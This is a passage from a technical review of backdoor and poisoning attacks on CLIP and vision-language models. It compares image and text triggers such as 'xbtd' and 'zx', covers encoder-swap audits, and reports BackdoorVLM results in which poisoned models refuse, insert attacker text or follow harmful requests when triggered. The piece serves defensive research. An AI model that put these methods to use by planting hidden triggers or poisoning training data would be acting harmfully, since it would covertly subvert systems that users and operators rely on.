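$$L_{\text{align}}+\lambda_c L_{\text{clean}}+\lambda_p L_{\text{spec}}.$$

$L_{\text{align}}$ makes aeroplane photos match the triggered car text. It also moves the embedding of that text away from the ordinary car text and towards the aeroplane text. With $v_b$, $v_{\text{car}}$ and $v_{\text{plane}}$ as the embeddings of the three texts, this second effect comes from the term

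$$\max\big(0,\ m+\cos(v_b,v_{\text{car}})-\cos(v_b,v_{\text{plane}})\big),$$

which reaches zero once the triggered text is closer to "aeroplane" than to "car" by the margin $m$. $L_{\text{clean}}$ preserves accuracy and keeps ordinary texts near their original embeddings. $L_{\text{spec}}$ stops the triggered text from matching photos of other things, and limits what "xbtd" does to texts about other subjects. The backdoor is therefore narrower than ToxicTextCLIP's, because it needs both the trigger and the right kind of query.

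Xiang and colleagues measure success with the query hijack rate. They take a list of class texts, replace the car text with its triggered version and show the model photos of aeroplanes. The rate is the share of these photos that the model matches with the triggered car text, even though the correct aeroplane text is also on the list. The hijack rate was 99.1%, while clean accuracy was 97.97%.

In a search of CIFAR-10 images, an aeroplane came first for every triggered query. COCO was a harder test, with 200 queries about cars and 5,000 candidate images, 250 of them aeroplanes. Adding the trigger raised the share of queries with an aeroplane in first place by 52.5 percentage points, and the share with one in the top five from 0% to 100%. When the system reordered only ten candidates, one of them an aeroplane, the trigger raised the share with the aeroplane in first place by 89 points.

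The backdoor can also affect image generation when the generator is clean. Some systems produce several pictures and use CLIP to select the one that best fits the request. In a test on 500 groups of pictures, clean CLIP selected an aeroplane 24.8% of the time when the query was clean, while the backdoored CLIP selected one every time when the query contained the trigger. A classifier that used only the image encoder was almost unaffected, with an exposure of 0.17%.

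The ranking results are better evidence than the high hijack rate that BadTextTower's distinguishing feature is a backdoor in the text encoder. In a control test, Xiang and colleagues trained the image encoder instead and got the same hijack rate of 0.991. But the gain in ranking was only 21.5 points, compared with 96.5 points in the same test for the version that changes the text encoder.

The attack also worked with birds or cats in place of cars and with "cfra" as the trigger. The target was always an aeroplane, so it is unclear how well the method would work for targets that are harder to tell apart. As with "zx", the attacker has to get "xbtd" into other people's queries.

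In 2022, Struppek and colleagues put their text encoder with 32 backdoors into an image search system without further changes. Changing a single character in the query brought up images close to the attacker's texts. This is a precedent for BadTextTower, which Xiang and colleagues present as filling a gap because the CLIP backdoors they had tested did not turn the text encoder into a reusable carrier. Struppek and colleagues showed 32 example searches, whereas Xiang and colleagues measured success rates in search, ranking and selection.

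Defences that inspect only the image encoder, such as DECREE, would miss both attacks because neither changes that encoder. AMDET scans text encoders for hidden triggers, so it is better suited to them, but it came out before BadTextTower.

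## What each attack does when the model is reused

Developers rarely use a downloaded CLIP exactly as the attacker tested it. In June 2026, Xiang and colleagues rebuilt five published backdoors on the same version of CLIP and measured what each did in several uses, from image classifiers to text searches. They call the audit Deployment-Interface Footprint Evaluation (DIFE).

All five models start from OpenAI's ViT-B/32 weights, and most of the tests use CIFAR-10. Each poisoned model stays frozen during the audit, so differences between uses cannot come from retraining it. The audit excludes AdvCLIP and Ye's noise because neither attack produces a tampered model to reuse.

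The table gives the share of cases in which the attack produced the attacker's target. A dash means that the trigger or the target does not apply to that use. Xiang and colleagues keep these cases separate from zeros, because a zero would mean that the attack was tried and failed.

| Attack | Zero-shot classification | Classifier trained on image embeddings | Image-text retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
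| BadEncoder | 99.98% | 99.96% | 0.01% |
| Liang BadCLIP | 99.94% | 99.92% | 0.01% |
| Carlini and Terzis | 100.00% | 100.00% | 0.01% |
| Bai BadCLIP | 9.73% | 100.00% | 0.10% |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 9.71% | – | 0.09% |

With ten classes, chance would give a rate near 10%. Repeating the classification tests with other random seeds changed the rates for the first three attacks in the table by only a few hundredths of a point. Several other numbers need more careful interpretation, including the 100% for Bai BadCLIP and the whole retrieval column.

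### Swapping the encoders

Xiang and colleagues combined encoders from the poisoned model with encoders from a clean one to find out which encoder carries a backdoor. This works because both models started from the same weights, so their embeddings remain comparable. Encoders from two models trained separately from scratch could not normally be combined this way.

| Attack | Both clean | Only image encoder poisoned | Only text encoder poisoned | Both poisoned |
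|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 9.88% | 99.98% | 9.88% | 99.98% |
| Liang BadCLIP | 9.92% | 99.93% | 9.94% | 99.94% |
| Carlini and Terzis | 9.91% | 99.99% | 9.94% | 100.00% |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.09% |
| BadTextTower | 0.10% | 0.10% | 99.10% | 99.10% |

The BadEncoder row is a useful check on the method. The attack doesn't modify the text encoder, and swapping that encoder has no effect on the results, as expected.

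The rows for Liang BadCLIP and for Carlini and Terzis are more informative, because ordinary contrastive training on poisoned pairs can change both encoders. The backdoor still ended up almost entirely in the image encoder. Let $a_{00}$ be the success rate with both encoders clean, $a_{10}$ the rate with only the image encoder poisoned, and $a_{11}$ the rate with both poisoned. The image encoder's share of the effect is

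$$\frac{a_{10}-a_{00}}{a_{11}-a_{00}},$$

which for Liang BadCLIP is $0.9001/0.9002$, or 99.99%. This supports Carlini and Terzis's argument that varied captions steer the backdoor into the image encoder.

The same formula would assign half of ToxicTextCLIP's effect to each encoder, but poisoning both encoders changes the result by only 0.04 percentage points. Xiang and colleagues therefore ignore the ratio when this change is less than five points. They appear to have used a different test for ToxicTextCLIP, since its clean rate is 0.13% rather than about 10%. Its 0.09% rate with both encoders poisoned matches its retrieval score.

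Xiang and colleagues predict from the swaps which uses of the model a backdoor will affect, and report that the predictions held for all four attacks with a clear image or text result. For the three image attacks, the rates with both encoders poisoned are identical to the zero-shot rates in the audit, so those cells don't test the prediction. The classifiers trained on image embeddings do test it, and the backdoor carried over to them as predicted.

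### Why an image trigger does little in a text search

An image backdoor stays inactive in a text search for photos if none of the photos carries the patch. The text encoder embeds the query as usual, and the image encoder embeds the clean photos almost as it did before the attack.

Some of the audit's zeros don't measure the strength of the attacks. In the searches of COCO photos, the three image backdoors and Bai BadCLIP changed the results by 0.000 on all six measures. The audit compares a triggered query with a clean one, but these attacks have no triggered query. Under Xiang and colleagues' own rule, these cells should probably be marked as not applicable.

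An attacker could instead upload a patched photo to the collection. Even then, success in classification would not guarantee success in search. Let $x\oplus e$ be the patched photo and $t^*$ the text for the target class. Zero-shot classification picks the target if

$$s(x\oplus e,t^*)>s(x\oplus e,t)\quad\text{for every other class text }t.$$

A search for $t^*$ puts the photo first only if

$$s(x\oplus e,t^*)>s(x',t^*)\quad\text{for every other photo }x'.$$

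Classification compares one photo with several texts, while text-to-image search compares one text with several photos. A patched dog photo can therefore match "aeroplane" better than it matches "dog" and still rank below every real aeroplane photo in a search for "aeroplane".

The audit's retrieval column doesn't show how often this happens, because its description doesn't specify whether the 0.01% comes from triggers in the image or the text, or which of several measures of success was used. Searches that start from a patched image are clearly vulnerable. In the InverTune tests, Liang BadCLIP brought target-related text into the top ten for more than 99% of triggered images. Zero-shot classification is also a small search of this kind, with the image as the query and the class texts as the collection.

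The audit also used the poisoned models to choose from groups of six pictures made by a clean generator, with one aeroplane in each group. Clean CLIP chose the aeroplane 24.8% of the time, compared with 15.6% for the model with Liang BadCLIP and 11.2% for the one with Carlini and Terzis's backdoor. No picture had a patch, so these drops are side effects of the retraining. A poisoned model can therefore rank ordinary pictures differently even when its backdoor is inactive.

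### Bai BadCLIP and the frozen encoder

In the audit, Bai BadCLIP worked only when the poisoned prompt component and the trigger noise were both present. With either missing, the success rate was about 10%, which is chance level. A system that uses the official encoders with hand-written prompts is therefore safe from this backdoor, as the audit's zero-shot score of 9.73% confirms.

The 100% result for a classifier trained on image embeddings is hard to reconcile with these results. Bai and colleagues leave CLIP's weights unchanged, so such a classifier would receive embeddings from the original image encoder and would not use the prompts. The noise could still act as a weak adversarial perturbation, but it had no measurable effect without the prompt component.

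The audit's appendix lists a 100% success rate for the attack's own validation test, which it labels "downstream classification" and which uses the prompt and the trigger together. The main results show the same 100% in a column that the audit defines as a classifier trained on frozen image embeddings. The validation score most likely ended up in the wrong column. Xiang and colleagues conclude that Bai BadCLIP remains fully active when a developer reuses the image features, but their own test of the separate components contradicts this.

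Retrieval results for Bai BadCLIP also differ. The audit reports 0.10%, while Bai and colleagues reported 98.3% on Flickr30K. The two results are compatible because Bai and colleagues put the noise on the query image and kept their prompt component in the system, while the audit used standard retrieval without that component.

The backdoor still works when a customer keeps the prompt component but changes the list of classes. In Jindal and colleagues' reproduction on ten datasets, the lowest ASR on unseen classes was 90.16%, on the texture dataset DTD.

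### Does a plain patch survive a linear probe?

The audit and the Liang BadCLIP paper report conflicting results when a developer trains a new classifier on a poisoned image encoder. Liang and colleagues found that a plain patch almost never worked after this training, with an ASR of 0.18% on ImageNet, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. In the audit, Carlini and Terzis's plain patch worked essentially every time on CIFAR-10.

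The two papers disagree only about patches planted through captions. Both find that Liang BadCLIP survives, with an ASR above 99%. Liang and colleagues did not include BadEncoder in their linear-probe test, and Jia and colleagues designed it to work through new classifiers.

Carlini and Terzis noticed the problem in 2021. When they poisoned the data to change the label of a single image, zero-shot classification and the linear probe were vulnerable together, but with a patch backdoor, zero-shot classification could be vulnerable when the probe was not. They left the reason to future research. They trained their probe on 50,000 ImageNet images, as Liang and colleagues later did, so the two groups found the gap under similar conditions.

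| | Liang and colleagues | Xiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
| Data used to plant the patch | 500,000 pairs from CC3M, 1,500 of them poisoned | Not stated |
| Classes in the new classifier | 1,000 (ImageNet) | 10 (CIFAR-10) |
| ASR of the plain patch | 0.18% | 100.00% |

Singh and colleagues found that clean and triggered images form separate clusters in a poisoned CLIP, which helps explain how the results can be so extreme. A linear probe is trained only on clean images, so it has to extrapolate to the triggered cluster. If that cluster is tight, nearly all the triggered images will get the same label, and the attack will succeed almost every time or almost never, depending on which class region the cluster falls in.

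The number of classes probably matters. On CIFAR-10, the cluster only has to be closer to aeroplanes than to nine other classes, most of them very different. On ImageNet, there are 999 alternatives to "banana", including other fruit. But the number of classes doesn't fully explain the result, because a cluster in an arbitrary place would be classified as aeroplane only about one time in ten on CIFAR-10, and the audit's patch achieved this with every seed. Something in the training must have pulled the patched images towards real aeroplanes.

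The data used to plant the backdoor could have caused this. If the audit planted its patch using CIFAR-10 images and short class texts, training would have pulled clean aeroplane images and patched images towards the same sentence, and so towards each other. In CC3M, captions about bananas vary and few of the photos show bananas, so the pull would be weaker. The rebuilt models' accuracy of 97% to 98% on CIFAR-10 is consistent with training on that dataset, but the paper doesn't confirm it. The amount of poison may also differ. Xiang and colleagues report a poisoning rate of 30% for BadTextTower but don't give one for the image attacks, while Liang and colleagues poisoned 0.3% of their pairs.

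BadEncoder offers indirect evidence that the data used to plant a backdoor can matter this much. Its ASR in a trained classifier fell sharply when Bai and colleagues planted the backdoor with too few images or with pictures of house numbers. The comparison is only suggestive because BadEncoder works directly on image embeddings.

The type of encoder may also explain the difference, since both negative results come from ResNet-50. But ResNet-50 cannot prevent backdoors from carrying over in general, because those from BadEncoder and Liang BadCLIP both carry over to classifiers trained on it. The published data do not distinguish between these explanations. Training an ImageNet probe on the audit's poisoned model would show how much of the difference comes from the classification task.

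Training a new classifier sometimes removed the patch backdoor in the ImageNet results, but the backdoor clearly survived in one case in the audit. Developers should therefore not assume that training a new classifier will remove it.

### Why ToxicTextCLIP looks so much weaker

Yao and colleagues reported that a trigger phrase brought a boat into the top five results for about 99% of queries. In the audit's version of ToxicTextCLIP, the target reached the top five only 7.5% of the time. Xiang and colleagues then tried seven other settings to strengthen the attack, and the best reached 21.5%.

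Yao and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 CLIP on a million image-text pairs, whereas the audit started from OpenAI's pretrained ViT-B/32. A model that has already learned from 400 million pairs may be harder to redirect with a few captions. But the mmPoison attack by Yang, He and colleagues redirected searches in the same OpenAI model by fine-tuning it on false captions, so text poisoning can still work on a pretrained model.

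Training time is a less likely cause. In Yao and colleagues' tests, the trigger made a boat the top result for more than 40% of queries within two or three epochs, and training in the audit lasted five or ten. Doubling the training time alone left the audit's result at 7.5%. Tripling the poisoned data alone raised it only to 8.5%, but doubling both gave the 21.5%.

The amount of poison is harder to compare. The audit poisoned 0.1% to 0.3% of its data, while Yao and colleagues needed only 50 to 75 poisoned examples among a million pairs to bring a boat into the top five for over 80% of queries. The number of poisoned pairs seems to matter more than their share, but the audit doesn't report the size of its training set, so that number can't be calculated. The searches also differed. Yao and colleagues used COCO, with 25 images of each class, so any of 25 boats could count as a hit. The audit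 measured its success rate on CC3M and doesn't report how many targets were in the collection.

Xiang and colleagues conclude that poisoning captions does not give the attacker control of the text encoder. Their evidence is weak, because the backdoor they tested had barely worked in the first place. One of their main tests, in which the system reordered a fixed list, also had little room to show an effect. The target already came first 98.5% of the time without the trigger, so the trigger could have added at most 1.5 points. It lowered the rate to 96.0%. BadTextTower started from 3.5% in its version of the test, which left far more room for an increase.

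The COCO searches were a better test of promotion, and in them the trigger had no effect on how often the target came first. But Xiang and colleagues ran them only on the 7.5% version, which was not the strongest.

Yao and colleagues' original result is evidence of control through the text encoder. They trained on CC3M, searched COCO and changed only the words of the query. Since the photos and the model stayed the same, the shift towards boats must have come from how the text encoder embedded the phrase. The audit therefore casts doubt on whether the attack works when someone fine-tunes OpenAI's released weights, but it doesn't overturn the result for a model trained on poisoned captions from the start.

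### The attacks compared

The table draws on the audit and the original papers. "None" means the attack leaves the model unchanged. The last column lists only uses in which someone has measured an effect.

| Attack | Point of entry | Trigger or altered input | Component that carries the effect | Data the attacker needs | Uses affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Terzis | Training data | Plain patch | Image encoder | A few hundred altered pairs | Zero-shot classification; trained classifiers in some tests |
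| BadEncoder | Released weights | White square | Image encoder | Thousands of unlabelled images and at least one picture of the target | Zero-shot and trained classifiers |
| Liang BadCLIP | Released weights or training data | Optimised patch | Image encoder | 1,500 poisoned pairs, plus about 12,000 pairs to optimise the patch | Zero-shot and trained classifiers; searches that start from a patched image |
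| Bai BadCLIP | Prompt learning | Faint noise | Prompt network, together with the noise | 16 labelled images per class | Classification and image-query searches that use the attacker's prompts |
| AdvCLIP | Input | Universal adversarial patch | None | Captioned images and the victim's public encoder | Retrieval and trained classifiers |
| Ye and colleagues | Input | Faint noise made for each image | None | Labelled images and CLIP as a surrogate | CLIP and separate image classifiers |
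| mmPoison | Training data | No trigger, only false captions | Either encoder | 125 false pairs in the smaller test | Text searches for the chosen subject |
| ToxicTextCLIP, trigger phrase | Training data | Word or sentence | Text encoder | About 100 altered pairs for the word trigger, and a large set of captions to choose from | Text searches in the original tests, but not reliably in the audit |
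| *Rickrolling the Artist* | Released weights | Look-alike letter, emoji or word | Text encoder | Ordinary text | Image generation and text searches |
| BadTextTower | Released weights | Short string before a query | Text encoder | Labelled images | Text searches, ranking and choosing among pictures |

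## Why most attacks put the trigger in the image

In published tests, image triggers mostly affect classifiers and text triggers mostly affect searches. People use CLIP for both tasks, but researchers have published more backdoors with image triggers. The size of the gap depends on what one counts, and including adversarial attacks can make it look larger than it is.

### Counting attacks by trigger

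A simple rule is to count each attack once, by the input that carries the trigger when the victim uses the model. A patch backdoor is then an image attack even if the attacker also changed captions during training. The count excludes defences, and it also excludes mmPoison because mmPoison has no trigger.

By this rule, Kuniyilh and Machacy's January 2026 survey contains two CLIP attacks with image triggers and none with text triggers. The two are Carlini and Terzis's patch, which is in the survey's main table, and Liang BadCLIP, which is in its text. The table's other four rows are two attacks on image models other than CLIP, one attack on graph data, and CleanCLIP, a defence. The survey lists no adversarial attacks, so excluding them doesn't change the count.

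Two attacks are too few to show an imbalance, and the survey leaves out both mmPoison and ToxicTextCLIP. Two attack papers review more of the earlier work: ToxicTextCLIP and *Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which covers CLIP and similar models. The table leaves out each paper's own attack.

| Review of earlier attacks | All attacks through the image | Adversarial attacks among them | Image-trigger backdoors | Text-trigger backdoors |
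|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuniyilh and Machacy | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Yao and colleagues | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Zhang, Yu and colleagues | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

Excluding adversarial attacks from the count matters only for Yao's list, where AdvCLIP and Ye's noise make up a third of the image attacks. Zhang, Yu and colleagues classify Bai's BadCLIP as an attack with triggers in both images and text. It counts as an image attack here because the attacker adds noise only to the image, and the prompt component computes the text part.

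All three lists omit the text-encoder backdoors that Struppek and colleagues published in 2022. With those, BadTextTower, and Zhang and Yu's own attack added, the longest list has five text-trigger backdoors, and adding BadCLIP++ and the two attacks on federated prompt learning brings its image-trigger backdoors to eight. Neither total is complete, but the ratio of eight to five suggests that text attacks are much less rare than they can seem. At least three of the five text attacks appeared in November 2025 or later, so the imbalance used to be larger.

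Yao and colleagues (2025) built their own baseline because, they wrote, there was no existing text backdoor for CLIP to compare theirs with. That claim was reasonable for attacks through training captions, since the earlier attack by Struppek and colleagues changed an encoder's weights directly. Defence papers still mostly describe image triggers. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (August 2026) describes the typical attack as a visual trigger plus a replaced caption, and *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (September) also defines CLIP backdoors by their visual trigger.

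### Who supplies the image and who supplies the text

In zero-shot classification, the operator fixes the class texts in advance. Only the image changes, and it often comes from a user or a camera. An attacker who wants to activate a backdoor after deployment can therefore alter the image but usually not the text.

Both BadCLIP attacks rely on this division. Liang and colleagues optimise a visual pattern, while Bai and colleagues add noise to the image and let a small network compute the matching text context. Neither attacker has to change what the operator typed. According to *BadCLIP++*, triggers that combine a patch with a phrase are less practical because the backdoor works only when both are present.

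This is probably the best explanation for image triggers in attacks on classifiers, but it does not explain why researchers attack classifiers so often. In text search the roles are reversed. The user types the query and the operator holds the images, so a word is the more natural trigger. Researchers probably focus on classification partly because it is easy to measure, though this is an inference. Labelled test sets already exist, and measuring the attack success rate requires only one target class.

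### Pixels can change gradually, but words cannot

Attackers can optimise an image trigger with the same tool that trains the model. If $L$ is the attacker's loss and $e$ the patch, each step changes the patch to

$$e-\eta\,\nabla_e L,$$

and the result is still a valid patch once the pixel values are back in range. A small step usually has a small, predictable effect.

Words don't allow this. Let $c_w$ be the vector for word $w$. The gradient estimates the effect of replacing $w$ with another word $w'$ as

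$$(c_{w'}-c_w)\cdot\nabla_{c_w}L,$$

but this estimate is reliable only for small moves, and two words can be far apart. The attacker has to test candidates, and their number grows quickly. With an invented vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are 2.5 billion possible triggers of two pieces. Training can also produce vectors that lie between words, as prompt learning does, but nobody can type those into a search box.

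Yao and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they generated captions. They say that directly perturbing a caption's embedding often fails because CLIP's embedding space is sparse and small changes can destroy the meaning, so they mix in the photo's embedding.

The explanation is plausible, but it is an inference about why researchers prefer images. It also fits adversarial attacks better than backdoors, because an adversarial attack has to find a pattern that already misleads the model, whereas a backdoor attacker can choose almost any pattern and train the model to respond to it. White squares, the word "zx" and a Cyrillic letter all worked as triggers without optimisation. In Liang BadCLIP, optimisation mattered mainly for getting past defences.

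Zhang, Yu and colleagues use the flexibility of pixels to control a text trigger. The trigger is an ordinary word, and they add noise $\delta$ to the poisoned training images. With $t$ as a text containing the trigger and $y^*$ as the attacker's chosen answer, the noise solves one of two problems:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L(x+\delta,t,y^*)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L(x+\delta,t,y^*).$$

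Noise that raises the loss makes the image less useful for predicting the attacker's answer, so the model learns to rely more on the word. Noise that lowers the loss has the opposite effect. The attacker can therefore strengthen or weaken the backdoor without choosing new poisoned examples. For example, a shop that secretly promotes one product might want the backdoor to work often enough to profit but not so often that customers notice. The attacker must control the fine-tuning as well as the data.

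### Methods inherited from image classifiers

Backdoor research began with image classifiers, and its triggers carried over to CLIP. Zhang, Yu and colleagues trace backdoor attacks back to BadNets, an early attack that put a white or black square in the bottom right corner of an image. BadEncoder's main trigger is a white square in the same corner. Jindal and colleagues took three of their four test triggers from attacks on image classifiers and adapted them to prompt learning.

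According to *Meta-Research on Backdoors* (2026), a review of attacks on models that combine images and text, early studies used small image datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10 and reported clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR). CLIP papers still use CIFAR-10 and both measures. A researcher who builds on this work already has a trigger, a dataset and baselines for an image attack.

The history is well documented, but its role in the imbalance between image and text triggers is an inference. Text triggers had precedents too. Researchers had planted backdoors in text classifiers by 2019, and Yao and colleagues took the trigger "zx" from a 2020 attack on language models. CLIP researchers could have borrowed from that work sooner. They may have chosen image methods partly because of their background, since much of the work on CLIP appears at computer-vision conferences.

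The field did not inherit a common benchmark. *Meta-Research on Backdoors* found that 14 of 16 papers built their own datasets and only a quarter justified their assumptions about the attacker. Researchers' shared habits therefore explain the use of patches better than a need to compare results on the same test.

### Reused encoders and printed patches

Attackers may also put the trigger in the image because an attack on the image encoder reaches more systems. Zhang, He and colleagues, who developed the defence RVPT, cite evidence that a backdoored CLIP can pass its weakness on to models that use it to process images. *Under the Skin* (2026) describes BadVision as the first attack to backdoor self-supervised vision encoders that large vision-language models reuse.

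These papers explain why a backdoored image encoder is dangerous, but they do not show that developers reuse image encoders more often than text encoders, or that this led researchers to choose image triggers. CLIP's text encoder is also widely reused in image generators. An attacker would naturally use an image trigger against a classifier that discards the text encoder and a text trigger against a generator that discards the image encoder.

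Image triggers also have the advantage that they can be printed. An attacker can put a printed patch on an object and leave it where a camera will see it, without access to the computer. *BadCLIP++* comes close to giving this reason for its QR-style trigger. Two reviews of attacks on vision-language models also mention a physical backdoor, one of them in an autonomous driving system.

For most CLIP attacks, however, printing the trigger is only a possibility. Liang BadCLIP failed on real objects. BadCLIP++ usually worked, but it appeared in 2026, years after image triggers had become the norm. Printing may have encouraged researchers to use visible patches, but it cannot explain the many attacks that use invisible noise.

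### Why text deserves more attention

An attacker who poisons training data with a patch usually needs false captions as well, because the captions link the patch to the target. Kuniyilh and Machacy say that attackers can leave the captions unchanged in Carlini and Terzis's method, but that would work only for photos whose captions already mention the target. When the captions are false, a defender who checks whether they fit their images may catch the poison without knowing what the patch looks like.

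BadEncoder needs no captions because its attacker changes the encoder directly, and Bai BadCLIP uses class labels instead. The dependence on text therefore comes from poisoning image-caption data, not from using an image trigger.

Yao and colleagues argue that text triggers are also more durable than image triggers. Websites often compress or crop images, which can damage a pattern of pixels, but captions usually stay intact when people copy them or add them to datasets. The argument is sensible, and the many CC3M images that no longer matched their original hashes show how often image files change. But their main experiments don't compare how well the two kinds of trigger survive such changes. A large, high-contrast patch might survive compression, and a dataset builder who replaced web captions with machine-written ones would remove a text trigger completely.

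A text trigger also gets into a search system more easily, because people type their queries. In Zhang and Yu's example, an attacker chooses "T-shirt" as the trigger, and an online shop then shows one particular product whenever a customer's query contains that word. The attacker needs no access to the system after deployment, because customers supply the trigger. Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested this kind of backdoor with CLIP and BLIP-2 on answering questions about images and on composed image retrieval, in which the user supplies a photo and describes how the desired image should differ from it.

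Ordinary words have a disadvantage during training, because the clean data may contain many correct examples with "T-shirt" in the text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues studied this by poisoning the data in four ways:

- They changed the answer for every training example that contained the trigger word, which left no clean examples of it.
- They changed the answer for only some of those examples.
- They left the original data alone and added copies of other examples, with the trigger word inserted and the answer changed.
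- They left the original data alone and added new texts that ChatGPT had written around the trigger word.

They found that the attack success rate depended heavily on how common the word was in the remaining clean data and on the quality of the added examples. An attacker therefore has to choose between a rare string, which is easy to plant but which hardly anyone types, and a common word, which users type on their own but which has to compete with correct examples. Patches avoid this conflict during training, although someone still has to put the patch on an image later.

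### When the model reads instructions

Generative vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, allow a closer comparison of text and image triggers because every query can contain both text and an image. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) tested three text triggers, five image triggers and four combined triggers on two open models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The text triggers were stronger and more reliable.

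The benchmark covers five attack goals: making the triggered model refuse to answer, add the attacker's text to a normal answer, follow a harmful request, replace one concept with another, or describe a picture the attacker chose in advance. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for one text trigger, one patch and one pattern blended into the whole image, with about 1% of the training data poisoned.

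| Goal | LLaVA: text | LLaVA: patch | LLaVA: blended | Qwen: text | Qwen: patch | Qwen: blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 100.0% | 0.0% | 97.3% | 99.9% | 5.2% | 64.3% |
| Add text | 100.0% | 0.0% | 93.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 29.9% |
| Follow harmful requests | 99.7% | 32.3% | 95.4% | 100.0% | 37.2% | 69.0% |
| Replace a concept | 73.0% | 17.1% | 70.2% | 77.5% | 19.9% | 36.3% |
| Describe another picture | 98.4% | 0.6% | 93.8% | 99.0% | 3.0% | 72.2% |

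The patch scored 32.3% on LLaVA, below the 35.6% of harmful requests that the original LLaVA already followed without any trigger. On LLaVA, the blended pattern worked almost as well as text, but it worked much less well on Qwen. *BackdoorVLM* suggests that models learn large changes to an image more easily than small patches.

All three text triggers had an ASR of at least 97.6% on every goal except replacing a concept, where it ranged from 18.2% to 77.5%. That goal depends more on the image, and one text trigger did worse on it than the blended pattern on Qwen.

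With combined triggers, the models relied almost entirely on the text. The text half alone usually worked nearly as often as both halves together, while the image half alone never succeeded more than 11.2% of the time. The image did help in attacks that replaced concepts. One such attack on LLaVA succeeded 47.7% of the time with its text half, 8.3% with its image half and 62.5% with both.

*BackdoorVLM* attributes the difference to the models' strong sensitivity to written instructions. The training set-up may also have favoured text, because these tests froze the vision encoder and trained the language model that reads the text. But patches worked even with a frozen encoder when more of the data was poisoned. In a separate test of this kind, apparently on LLaVA, poisoning 5% of the data gave the patch an ASR of 99.3% for refusals and 95.5% for added text. Much of the advantage of text may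 therefore be that it needs fewer poisoned examples.

The result doesn't directly apply to CLIP, which compares images with texts and doesn't follow instructions. In Bansal and colleagues' tests, CLIP learned to respond to patch triggers from very few poisoned pairs, although they trained it for 64 epochs and *BackdoorVLM* trained LLaVA for only two.

Even in generative models, where users type instructions and text triggers work better, researchers have mostly chosen image triggers. *BackdoorVLM* lists ten representative earlier attacks on these models, of which seven use image triggers, three combine image and text triggers, and none uses text alone. Researchers may have chosen images out of habit, or because backdoor research on language models already covered text triggers, making image triggers the more obvious thing to study once models began accepting images. Access to the input cannot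 explain the preference, because the user supplies both the image and the text.
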